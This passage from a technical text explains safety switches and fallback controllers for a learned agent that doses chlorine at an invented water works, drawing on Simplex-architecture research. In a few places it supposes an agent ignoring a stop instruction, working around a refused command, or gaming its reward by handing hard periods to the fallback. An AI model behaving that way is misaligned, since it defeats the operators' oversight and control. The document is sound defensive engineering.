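Switching at 0.8, where the tolerance band ends, is early enough for the fallback to work. When the reading crosses 0.8, the true level is at least 0.7, and it falls no lower than 0.4 before the standby pump takes effect.

The margin disappears if the changeover is slow. If an operator has to start the standby pump by hand and needs 30 minutes instead of 5, the total delay is 55 minutes and the switching point rises to 0.85. Switching at 0.8 could then let the true level fall to 0.15. With these figures, the band allows a total delay of at most 50 minutes.

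A larger sensor error has the same effect. With the original delay of 30 minutes, the band is too late once the analyser reads more than 0.3 too high. The drifting analyser described earlier exceeds that error after day 15. Suppose the pump fails on day 20, when the reading is 1.0 and the true level is 0.6. The reading takes 20 minutes to fall to 0.8, by which time the true level is 0.4. Thirty minutes later the true level is 0.1, although the works could have withstood either the drift or the pump failure alone.

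The rate in the formula has to be the fastest credible one, and a pump can stop suddenly instead of failing gradually. If it does, and the water passes through a well-mixed tank that takes two hours to exchange its volume, losing the whole 2.0 mg/L dose makes the level fall at first by 2.0/120, or about 0.017 mg/L per minute. The switching point is then 0.8, exactly at the edge of the band. There is far more room at the upper limit. If the level can rise as fast as it falls in the original example, the upper switching point is 4.0 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 3.6, well above the top of the band at 1.2.

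Each term in the formula rests on an assumption that somebody must keep true. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) derives a comparable threshold for a battery-powered rover, which turns back to its last charging station when the battery runs low. The threshold is valid only if the way back uses no more energy than the way out. The rover's usual navigation software does not guarantee this, so when the mission planner turns the rover back, the navigation software must switch to its own fallback too. At the water works, the changeover takes the assumed 5 minutes only if somebody maintains the standby pump and keeps its chlorine tank full.

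### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a general form of this reasoning from computer science. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. Their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left and the last attempt to change them had brought the process down. To demonstrate their alternative, they invited audiences to insert bugs into a program balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before the change.

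The architecture has a high-performance controller, which nobody has to prove safe, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The choice depends on the recoverable region, the set of plant states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant within its hard limits. In each control period:

1. The high-performance controller, here the agent, proposes a command.
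2. The decision module works out which states the plant could reach before the next decision if it carried out the command.
3. The module tests whether all those states respect the hard limits and whether the plant would end the period inside the recoverable region.
4. If the command passes both tests, the plant carries it out. If not, the fallback controller takes over until conditions allow the agent to return.

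The second test in step 3 ensures that the switch happens early enough. A command can keep the plant within its limits for the next five minutes and still leave it in a state from which the fallback controller cannot recover it.

In the failing pump example, the level could fall by 0.25 in the 25 minutes the standby pump needs to take effect after switching, so the recoverable region begins at a true level of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The level could fall by another 0.05 before the next check, so the agent may continue only if the true level is at least 0.5. Adding 0.1 for the analyser gives a reading of 0.6, which matches the formula. The formula is the Simplex test for a plant with a single quantity to protect. Most plants have several, so the edge of the recoverable region is a surface instead of a single number.

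Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". It is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it is enough to know that the fallback could handle the result. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Separating the agent from its fallback in the same way lets a water works retrain the agent without repeating the safety analysis, as long as the plant and the fallback stay the same.

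Simplex requires someone to prove in advance that the fallback controller works and to map its recoverable region. Simplex will switch to the fallback too often if the mapped region is too small, and too late if it is too large.

### Checking the fallback while the plant runs

For plants with linear behaviour and linear limits, engineers can compute a fallback controller and a switching rule together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for other plants. Their version of the Simplex architecture checks safety at run time instead of proving it in advance, so even a faulty fallback controller cannot make the plant unsafe.

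The system always keeps a tested plan in reserve. When the agent proposes a command, the fallback controller adds further commands to form a sequence. The decision module simulates this sequence and accepts it only if the plant stays within its limits at every step and would continue to do so if the last command were repeated forever. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

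The plant starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, which proves that there is a safe plan at every step. A module that rejected every command from the agent would also satisfy this proof, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover and the fallback controller and decision module always find it.

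Both of their case studies are simulations. In one, robots cross a circle to reach the opposite side. With seven robots, the fallback controller once produced a plan in which two paths crossed, and the decision module rejected it and followed the stored plan to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

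In the other study, groups of F-16 aircraft fly towards one another. The fallback controller consists of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. Four aircraft passed safely either way, but the networks alone forced them into detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart instead of 1,600.

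The approach depends on an accurate model of the plant and a last command that is safe to repeat indefinitely. A car can stop at the side of the road, but a water works has to keep dosing chlorine. If consumption were certain to stay between 1.0 and 2.0 mg/L, any constant dose from 2.2 to 5.0 mg/L would keep the chlorine level within the hard limits. Without such a bound, there is no permanently safe sequence to store. Computing time is less of a concern, because checking the seven robots with an allowance for sensor error took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and chlorine levels change over minutes.

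### Correcting a command instead of switching

A safety filter corrects individual commands while leaving the agent in control. In each period, it searches for the command closest to the agent's proposal that keeps the plant inside a safe region. Suppose the true level should stay at 0.5 or above, consumption is 1.0 and the agent proposes a dose of 1.3. The filter would raise the dose to 1.5 and leave the next decision to the agent. Simplex would reject the proposal and give control to the fallback controller, which might restore the normal dose of 2.0.

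Hobbs and colleagues value filters because the corrections are smooth and no larger than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every period, which may take too long or have no solution. They also note that the filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out actuators. Blending the two controllers' commands in changing proportions gives a smoother transition, but the commands can cancel each other out, and the mixture is difficult to prove safe.

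For a dosing pump that changes its setpoint every few minutes, computing time and rapid switching matter much less than for a robot. Sensor drift is a stronger reason to prefer switching to a fallback over using a filter. If the filter takes the chlorine level from the drifting analyser, each day it receives a reading of about 1.0 and a proposal to cut the dose by 0.02. The predicted result, 0.98, is well above 0.5, so the filter allows the cut, and it would allow the next 39 as well. A filter is useful when the agent makes bad decisions from good data, but when the data are bad, the works needs to hand the decision from the agent to a fallback that does not rely on the same reading.

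### Regions for the current conditions

A recoverable region that covers every possible condition is usually smaller than it needs to be on a particular day. At the water works, the flow might halve at night, so properly dosed water would take 40 minutes to reach the analyser instead of 20. The total delay would then be 50 minutes, and if the level can still fall by 0.01 mg/L per minute, the switching point would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 mg/L. A works that used 0.8 all the time would be safe, but during the day it would switch to the fallback sooner than necessary.

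Jäger and colleagues automate this adjustment for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. How well the fallback controller recovers depends on how sharply the path bends, so they compute a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature before the robot is used. This takes about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller. While the robot drives, the decision module checks the path ahead and combines only the regions for bends the robot could meet while recovering. A state counts as recoverable only if it lies in all of these regions, so leaving out irrelevant bends makes the usable region larger. The look-up took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

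The robot also has two fallback controllers, a slow one that can recover from a wider range of positions and a faster one that can recover from a narrower range. With both available, the high-performance controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres in simulation before the switch acted, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one.

The tests also show that a proof can easily overestimate the time available. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control period ahead was enough. The robot strayed no more than 0.982 metres in thousands of runs, even though a deliberate fault reversed its steering. With the same look-ahead, it strayed by up to 3.3 metres in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ten periods ahead, or half a second, worked in the realistic simulation, but the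 real robot still broke the limit three times when it had both fallback controllers. Only a look-ahead of 15 periods kept it within the limit in every arrangement tested, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

The proof was correct for the equations, which left out the slipping wheels and the delay before the motors responded. Taking the changeover time in the chlorine formula from the pump's manual would be the equivalent mistake. A works should start the standby pump under realistic conditions, time how long the level takes to recover, and use the slowest result with some margin.

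### What the proofs assume about the sensor

A decision module can test whether the plant is in the recoverable region only if it has the plant's current state. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's states are observable. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended the architecture to cope with physical damage, such as a damaged wheel that adds friction, but its proofs explicitly assume that no sensor or actuator fails. They therefore don't cover the drifting analyser or the failing pump.

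The method still works when the error is limited. Mehmood and colleagues tested their robots with an error of up to 0.1 in position and velocity. In this case, the decision module predicts a set of possible positions for each robot and accepts a plan only if the entire set is safe. The sets grow with each step because the uncertainty in velocity adds to the uncertainty in position. Larger errors make the sets larger, which rules out more plans, including some that would have been safe.

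For chlorine, each extra 0.1 mg/L of possible error raises the switching point by 0.1 mg/L. The table uses the original rate of fall and the 30-minute delay.

| Largest possible error (mg/L) | Day on which the example's drift reaches it | Lower switching point (mg/L) | Room below the target of 1.0 (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.0 | 0 |
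| 0.6 | 30 | 1.1 | none |

When the error could be as large as 0.5, the switching point reaches the target, so the agent cannot run the process normally without triggering the fallback. The plant loses performance, but the guarantee still holds because the calculation allows for the error.

If drift has no known bound, the formula can't be used to set the switching point. Suppose the plant keeps assuming an error of at most 0.1 while the analyser drifts. On day 30, the decision module treats a reading of 1.0 as a true level of at least 0.9, but the true level is 0.4, already outside the recoverable region. If the pump began to fail that day, the true level would reach the hard limit of 0.2 just as the reading reached 0.8 and triggered the switch. The theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer apply to this plant because the error exceeds the assumed bound.

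Regular checks against an independent measurement can restore a bound. Just after a passed check, the error can be as large as the tolerance of that check, and it can then grow until the next one:

largest error = check tolerance + (fastest drift × time since the last check)

With a weekly hand sample, a tolerance of about 0.13 mg/L and a drift of 0.02 mg/L per day, the largest error is 0.13 + (0.02 × 7) = 0.27 mg/L. This puts the switching point at 0.77 mg/L, so the band at 0.8 is early enough, but leaves only 0.03 mg/L for errors in the hand test. If the analyser can drift twice as fast, the switching point rises to 0.91 mg/L and the band is too late. The error bound therefore depends on a maximum drift speed, which the works can estimate from the analyser's calibration records but cannot prove.

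By the same calculation, the possible error exceeds 0.3 from the ninth day after the last passed sample, and the band is then no longer early enough, whatever the analyser reads. A well-designed switch would therefore treat an overdue check as a reason to enter the conservative mode. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend something similar for physical systems that use large general-purpose AI models. They propose Simplex as the layer that protects the system while it runs, and want components to report an unknown or degraded status when their assumptions fail or uncertainty becomes too large.

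Wang and colleagues provide a precedent for switching to the fallback on doubt alone. Their decision module switches when the plant nears the edge of the recoverable region, and also when a monitor estimates that the plant's behaviour has departed too far from the model. A drift detector could serve as the monitor at the water works. But switching early helps only if the fallback controller does not rely on the same drifting analyser.

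## The switching logic: entering, holding and leaving the conservative mode

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves to another only when a written condition holds. It avoids the faults of a switch that compares every reading with a single threshold. With such a switch, one noisy sample would take control away from the agent, the next good sample would give it back, and a reading frozen at 1.0 mg/L would never trigger anything.

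### Four states and the conditions between them

The safety switch at the invented water works has four states:

- Normal: the agent sets the dose, within whatever authority it has at the time.
- Suspect: something looks wrong, and the switch waits for confirmation. The agent can raise the dose but not lower it.
- Conservative: the fallback controller sets the dose.
- Manual or shutdown: an operator sets the dose, or the process stops. A water works has no harmless way to stop dosing, so here this nearly always means manual control.

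The rule runs once a minute, with all concentrations in mg/L.

```
EVERY MINUTE, WORK OUT
  stale     = analyser's counter has not advanced for 4 min
              or reading has been identical for 20 min
              or agent has sent nothing for 15 min
  untrusted = newest hand sample differs from reading by over 0.13
              or last passed hand sample is over 8 days old
  outside   = reading below 0.8 or above 1.2
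  settled   = last 2 readings both between 0.9 and 1.1
  moved     = dose is over 0.2 away from the dose
              at the last passed hand sample

NORMAL
  stale or untrusted or agent requests it      -> CONSERVATIVE
  outside or moved                             -> SUSPECT

SUSPECT
  stale or untrusted or agent requests it      -> CONSERVATIVE
  4 min since "outside" began, not yet settled -> CONSERVATIVE
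  4 h since "moved" began, no passed sample    -> CONSERVATIVE
  settled and not moved                        -> NORMAL

CONSERVATIVE (latched)
  operator takes over or fallback fails        -> MANUAL OR SHUTDOWN
  operator releases, and cause recorded,
  and 2 new hand samples passed,
  and at least 6 h in this state               -> NORMAL, advice only

MANUAL OR SHUTDOWN
  operator releases and fallback passes a test -> CONSERVATIVE
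```

In NORMAL and SUSPECT, an operator can also take manual control at any time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. These numbers come from the delays and errors of the invented works. For example, the eight-day limit on hand samples follows from the earlier bound on the analyser's error.

The "moved" test is meant to catch drift that feedback hides, when the dose changes but the reading stays at 1.0. If the analyser drifted by 0.05 mg/L a day, the dose would be 0.25 away from its starting value on day 5, two days before the weekly sample. A real change in the river also sets off the test, but then the hand sample agrees with the analyser, the current dose becomes the new reference, and the agent carries on.

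### What each element prevents

The four-minute wait in the suspect state prevents a single noisy sample from causing a spurious trip, which is a switch to the conservative mode when nothing is wrong. If one reading in 1,000 is a random spike, a switch that acted on single readings would trip about ten times a week. The wait removes nearly all of these trips, although an air bubble that sits in the analyser for ten minutes would still cause one. Spurious trips also reduce trust in the system. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system that pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

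Waiting uses up time the fallback may need. The earlier calculation allowed 5 minutes between the reading leaving the band and the switch detecting this. Checking once a minute and then waiting four minutes uses all 5 minutes. With weekly hand samples, the switching point was 0.77 mg/L. Another 5 minutes of waiting would raise it to 0.82 mg/L, so switching at the band's limit of 0.8 mg/L would be too late.

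Separate thresholds for entering and leaving the suspect state prevent rapid alternation. If a reading at the edge of the band alternates between 0.79 and 0.81 each minute, a single threshold at 0.8 would clear the suspicion every other minute, and the four-minute timer would never run out. With the exit threshold at 0.9, the timer keeps running and the system enters the conservative mode. The drawback is that a reading that dips to 0.79 and then steadies at 0.88 also triggers the conservative mode, although 0.88 is within the tolerance band.

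A latch holds the conservative mode until someone releases it. Without one, control returns to the agent as soon as the triggering condition disappears, as it does at the research factory in Darmstadt once the tank temperature is back in range. This is dangerous when a sensor is drifting. On day 7 of the original drift, the analyser reads 0.14 too high. When the fallback restores the dose to 2.0, the true level returns to 1.0 and the reading settles at 1.14, inside the band. A switch based only on the reading would then return control to the agent with the analyser still faulty, possibly before anyone noticed the episode. Auto GCAS releases control automatically once the aircraft is clear of the ground, but at that moment there is no reason to doubt its instruments. The latch also has to survive a power cut, so the works should store its state in permanent memory and start in the conservative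 mode if the record is missing.

Frozen or missing readings need their own tests because they can look normal. Hobbs and colleagues list two simple software checks. One detects a missing heartbeat, a signal that a component sends regularly to show that it is running, and the other detects values outside a reasonable range. At the works, the heartbeat is a counter that the analyser advances with each new measurement. The analyser itself must supply the counter, because a gateway that keeps resending an old value can give each copy a new timestamp.

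The test for identical readings is a backup in case the counter is faulty, and it must trigger before a freeze is certain. If a reading freezes at 1.0 just as the dosing pump begins to fail, the true level falls by 0.2 during a 20-minute wait and by another 0.25 before the standby pump takes effect, which leaves 0.55. Waiting an hour would leave 0.15, which is below the hard limit.

A sensor failure should trigger a fallback only if the fallback can work without that sensor. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic pull-up if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit the aircraft might roll upside down and pull towards the ground. At the water works, a failed analyser is a reason to switch to the fallback controller, provided that controller does not need the analyser's readings.

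The switch itself can also stop working. A watchdog is a separate timer that the switch's program must reset in every cycle. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and selects the conservative mode. The trade publication TechTarget suggests that business software agents should similarly drop to a locked or limited mode if the network connection to their "kill switch" fails.

### Changing controllers without a jump in the dose

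Switching between controllers can itself disturb the process. Suppose the fallback is a PID controller with its own analyser, which reads 0.05 mg/L below target. The controller raises its calculated dose by 0.02 mg/L an hour. While the agent runs the pump, this correction never reaches the water, so the error remains and the calculated dose keeps rising. After 100 hours, the fallback would take over with a dose of 4.0 mg/L instead of 2.0 mg/L.

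Smooth transfer, which control engineers call bumpless transfer, prevents a jump in the dose when the fallback takes over. While the fallback is idle, its internal values follow the dose the pump is delivering, so its first command equals the current dose. The agent needs to follow the dose in the same way before it takes back control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists smooth transfer among eight safety mechanisms in the AI system that cools Google's data centres.

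When a sensor has drifted, however, the current dose may be wrong. On day 30 of the original example, the dose is 1.4 mg/L and the fallback should return it to 2.0 mg/L. This takes six minutes at 0.1 mg/L per minute. At 0.02 mg/L per minute it takes 30 minutes, which doubles the total delay in the switching formula. The works should let the dose rise quickly and fall slowly, because the true level is much closer to the lower hard limit than to the upper one.

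### Where the rule runs

The four states and their timers are simple enough to run on the PLC that controls the dosing pump. The PLC repeats the same instructions in the same order and keeps running if the network fails. Tests that need more memory, such as a CUSUM over months of hand samples, can run on a gateway between the agent and the PLC. The gateway sends the PLC a permit every minute, and the agent keeps control only while permits arrive. If the gateway crashes, the plant enters the conservative mode rather than running under an unsupervised agent.

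*Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving vehicles, argues that a monitor can be the trusted part of a system if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. Isolating the monitor is fairly easy on a PLC, but making its check sufficient is harder. A band check would miss the drifting analyser even if it were perfectly isolated, and running the same program on a second PLC would not help. *GURU* (2026), which places a rules engine between learned agents and validated software, cites experience from digital control in nuclear plants. The main concern about shared failures in those plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

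Suppose the works instead put the rule in the prompt, the text that gives a language-model agent its instructions. Under the rule, the agent must stop and call the operator if the reading leaves the band. The model might misread the value or treat 0.79 as close enough to 0.8. In a run lasting many hours, the instruction might lose its influence after thousands of later readings, or software that shortens the conversation might remove it. Because its task is to hold the level at 1.0, the model might also try one more dose correction instead of stopping.

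A PLC that compares 0.79 with 0.8 gives the same result every time, but CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different responses. A prompt that worked in ten tests could therefore fail in the eleventh. CISA's guidance says that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The false reports in the Korean trials support this. TechTarget claims, without giving evidence, that an agent able to ignore its kill switch will do so. The prompt should still describe the switch, so that the agent does not treat a refused command as a fault to work around.

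### Who may change the mode

The agent may request the conservative mode, and the switch grants every request without checking the reason. An unnecessary request reduces performance somewhat, whereas an unjustified return could leave people with unprotected water. The agent may also have information that justifies a request. The data-centre agent described by Gamble and Gao, for example, estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. If no action remains, requesting the fallback is sensible. Engineers should still count the requests, because a learning agent rewarded only for the hours when it is in control could raise its score by handing over the difficult hours.

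The agent is not allowed to leave the conservative mode or edit the thresholds. Even without write access, it can gradually move the tolerance band if the works recalculates the band from recent data, because the agent's own dosing affects those data. The thresholds should therefore be fixed numbers that an engineer changes through a recorded procedure.

Operators have more freedom to take control from the agent than to return it. Google's data-centre operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules. Auto GCAS lets pilots start a recovery, interrupt one or turn the system off. At the water works, an operator can choose manual control at any moment, but can release the agent from the conservative mode only when all the rule's conditions are met. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that a learned controller's authority over a plant should stay conditional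 on the mechanism that supervises it.

### Returning control in stages

Someone has to find and record the cause before the plant leaves the conservative mode. A cleaned analyser may get dirty again next month, and a faulty cable may pass the test and then fail overnight. If nobody finds a cause, the plant either stays in that mode or gets a new analyser.

Two new hand samples must then agree with the analyser. Their agreement shows that the error is small now, but not that the drift has stopped. A drift of 0.02 mg/L a day would hardly show even in samples taken a day apart, because the normal scatter of 0.05 mg/L is larger. The works therefore continues daily sampling during the return and starts the CUSUM at half its threshold, as it would after any recalibration.

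The minimum time in the conservative mode gives the plant time to respond to the switch. In the two-hour mixing tank considered earlier, a change in dose has had about 63% of its effect after two hours and 95% after six. Samples taken sooner would still partly reflect the agent's old dose. In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues similarly left out the first two hours of data after every change of controller.

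After release, the agent regains its authority in stages. The durations below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Minimum time | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Propose doses while the fallback stays in charge | 1 week | Proposals stay within 0.1 mg/L of the dose that hand samples show to be right |
| Narrow limits | Set the dose within 0.2 mg/L of the fallback's dose | 2 weeks | Every daily sample passes |
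| Full authority | Set any dose in its ordinary range | none | none |

With narrow limits and a fallback dose of 2.0, the agent cannot set the dose below 1.8. At normal consumption, this keeps the true level at 0.8 or higher, regardless of the analyser reading. If a condition fails at any stage, the plant returns to the conservative mode and the agent starts again with advice only.

Google followed a similar order when it introduced AI control in its data centres. From 2016, an AI system recommended actions that operators checked and carried out. By 2018, it controlled the cooling directly, within narrow limits that the company planned to widen as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao report that the operators prompted the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. An advice-only stage with no end date could tire staff in the same way.

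The advisory stage also reveals less than giving the agent control would, because the fallback's doses determine the readings and nobody sees how the plant would respond to a long series of the agent's own commands. Retraining on these data can make the agent worse. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of historical data from a rule-based controller that often repeated the same actions. Their model often learned to make predictions without using the actions, yet those predictions still looked accurate. An agent retrained while the fallback holds the dose at 2.0 mg/L could similarly lose the relation between dose and chlorine. Luo and colleagues detected the problem by changing one setpoint in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. At the works, adding 0.1 mg/L to the dose in the model should raise the predicted chlorine level by about 0.1 mg/L.

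### How a repaired sensor can mislead the agent

Recalibration corrects the reading but abruptly changes the agent's inputs. If a technician recalibrated the analyser on day 11 of the drift with the agent still in control, the reading would drop from 1.0 to 0.78 within minutes. This drop would trip the safety switch even though the true level had not changed.

The larger danger is that the agent has learned from the drifted readings. Suppose it retrains every day and estimates the water's consumption as the dose minus the reading. By day 30 the dose is 1.4 and the reading is 1.0, so the model has learned a consumption of 0.4 when the true figure is 1.0. The works then switches to the fallback, restores the dose to 2.0 and recalibrates the analyser, which now correctly reads 1.0. If the agent resumed control at this point, it would cut the dose to 1.4, which its model predicts is enough, and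 the true level would fall to 0.4 even though the sensor is now accurate. The advice-only stage would expose the error at once, because the agent would propose 1.4 when the hand samples show that 2.0 is needed.

An agent that retrains will correct such an error eventually, but new data accumulate slowly. The cooling agent collected about 300 samples a day and 10,000 a month, so a day after a recalibration, the new readings would make up only about 3% of a month's data. The works should remove or correct the readings taken since the last passed hand sample before it retrains the agent. Repairs elsewhere in the plant can cause similar jumps. Luo and colleagues mention that cleaning a heat exchanger immediately makes a chiller more efficient, and that changes to the software that carries out the agent's commands also altered the conditions it had learned.

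### Automatic return in Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, a person had to re-enable the high-performance controller after a switch. In other versions, the fallback stayed in control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) considered this a serious loss of performance. Their paper, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adds a condition for switching back automatically and retrains the neural controller while the fallback runs the plant.

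As in other Simplex designs, the decision module switches to the fallback when the neural controller issues an unrecoverable command, one that would take the plant out of the recoverable region. The condition for switching back has to be stricter than the absence of such a command, or the two controllers would alternate rapidly. One version simulates the neural controller for a number of steps and returns control to it only if none of them would trigger another switch. A simpler version requires the plant to be a set distance from the switching boundary. The return condition can affect performance but not the safety proof, because the decision module still checks every command after the return.

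During retraining, the neural controller runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing commands and a simulation works out what each would have done. The training penalises unrecoverable commands and rewards good performance. Phan and colleagues compared this with training on safe commands substituted for the bad ones. On a simulated pendulum, controllers trained on the substitutes proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties did so in none. A log of the fallback's good decisions is therefore poor training data for teaching an agent what to avoid.

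Phan and colleagues also tested the full method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the neural controller without its fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met.

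The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous and the device cannot remove it, so the fallback turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

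These are large improvements, but the method assumes that both controllers have the plant's full and correct state. If the chlorine analyser drifted, retraining would reward the wrong behaviour, because each cut in the dose would bring the false reading back to 1.0 and count as a success. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that Neural Simplex limits cooperation between its controllers to low-level control, and moves that cooperation closer to where the chlorine problem begins, to perception, the stage where a system interprets its sensor data.

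### A minimum time before return

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a timer instead. Once the fallback takes over their delivery robot, it must keep control for a minimum period called the dwell time. To choose this period, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. Within the region where the fallback always recovered, the slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so they set the dwell time to that value. The learned controller can return only after this period and only if the robot is within the safe region.

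In simulation, the switch kept the robot within its 1-metre limit but could slow it considerably. On a square track with sharp corners, a fully trained controller on its own strayed by up to 1.375 metres, and an undertrained one by up to 2.753. With switching, the largest deviations were 0.708 and 0.936 metres. Both exceeded the 0.681 metres predicted from earlier simulations, because those had not included such sharp corners. Switching reduced the fully trained controller's average speed from 0.730 to 0.492 metres per second, almost the same as the 0.490 of the fallback alone. On a gently curving track its speed hardly changed, which suggests that the fallback was seldom needed.

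Jäger and colleagues blame the lost speed partly on the long dwell time and partly on a cautious estimate of the region from which the fallback can recover. They suggest limiting the average time between switches, which would allow some earlier returns but require stricter monitoring. A quick return matters much less at the water works, where a few extra hours with the fallback use some extra chlorine. The robot drives for minutes, so losing a few seconds is more significant.

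Both methods return control based on the plant's measured state, so they work when the controller caused the problem and the sensors are accurate. The drifting analyser that settles at 1.14 mg/L would pass both kinds of test, so the works also needs the hand samples.

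## What the plant does in the conservative mode

After the safety switch acts, something still has to set the chlorine dose. The options range from leaving the agent in charge under tighter limits to stopping the process, and stronger options are not always safer. Day 30 of the original drift is a useful test of these options. Suppose the works has stopped taking hand samples, has none of the other checks, and only now discovers that the analyser is unreliable. The reading is 1.0 mg/L, the true level is 0.4 and the agent has cut the dose to 1.4.

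### Tighter limits for the agent

The mildest option leaves the agent in control but restricts how far and how fast it can change the dose. It needs only a little fixed software between the agent and the pump. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits for an agent that sets chilled-water valves in hotels. A command can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points in a five-minute cycle, and a second rule makes the valve hold its position for three cycles. Retraining cannot loosen these limits because no part of them is learned. A cautious mode could also stop the agent from experimenting. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time, which is hard to justify when the readings are in doubt.

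Speed limits protect against a sudden bad command, such as one that follows a spike in the readings, but they do little against drift. Even with the waits, a hotel valve could go from fully open to fully closed in about three hours, whereas the chlorine agent took 30 days to do its damage. A limit strict enough to block a change of 0.02 mg/L a day would also stop the agent from adjusting to changes in the river.

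Limits on the range work better, provided they are centred on the right dose. If the plant lets the agent move 0.2 mg/L either side of the current dose of 1.4 mg/L, the agent can reduce the dose to 1.2 mg/L, which puts the water at the lower hard limit. If the same range is centred on 2.0 mg/L, as in the staged return described earlier, the true level returns to at least 0.8 mg/L.

### Holding or restoring an earlier output

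Holding the last output requires only memory and suits brief interruptions. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, two of the ventilation controllers repeat their last action when a carbon dioxide reading is missing. The last action is probably still about right after a few minutes without data, but after a month of drift it is itself a result of the sensor's error. Holding the chlorine dose at 1.4 mg/L prevents any further decline but keeps the true level at 0.4 mg/L. If the water then starts to consume 1.5 mg/L, no chlorine is left.

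Returning to the original dose of 2.0 mg/L restores the level to 1.0, and still leaves 0.5 if consumption then rises to 1.5. The works can trust this dose because a hand sample confirmed its result at the time. An older dose is not necessarily safe. Yesterday's dose was 1.42, and the average over the past week was 1.48, which would leave a true level of only 0.48. Returning to the dose at the last passed hand sample limits the error carried over to the tolerance of that check, about 0.13 mg/L. This fallback requires a record of which doses passed, and it fails when the water has changed too much since then. For example, a dose of 2.0 keeps the level above 0.2 only while consumption stays below 1.8.

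The fallback must restore the dose per litre rather than the pump speed. At a flow of 10,000 litres a minute, a dose of 2.0 mg/L takes 20 grams of chlorine a minute. If the flow halves at night and the pump keeps its speed, the dose doubles to 4.0 mg/L and the chlorine level rises to 3.0 mg/L. If the flow doubles, the dose falls to 1.0 mg/L and the chlorine level to zero. The fallback therefore needs a flow meter, which can also drift. A meter that reads 10% low would cut the dose to 1.8 mg/L.

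A plant could also restore an earlier version of the agent. In the hotel system, an engineer can do this just by copying a file. This helps if the previous night's training went wrong, but not if an analyser is drifting, because the earlier version would receive the same false reading and cut the dose again.

### Conventional control and inherited faults

Unlike a fixed dose, a conventional controller, such as a PID controller, can respond to changes in the water. It also avoids any mistakes in the agent's learned model. But if it relies on the drifting analyser, it hides the error just as the agent did. On day 30 the reading matches the setpoint, so the controller leaves the dose at 1.4.

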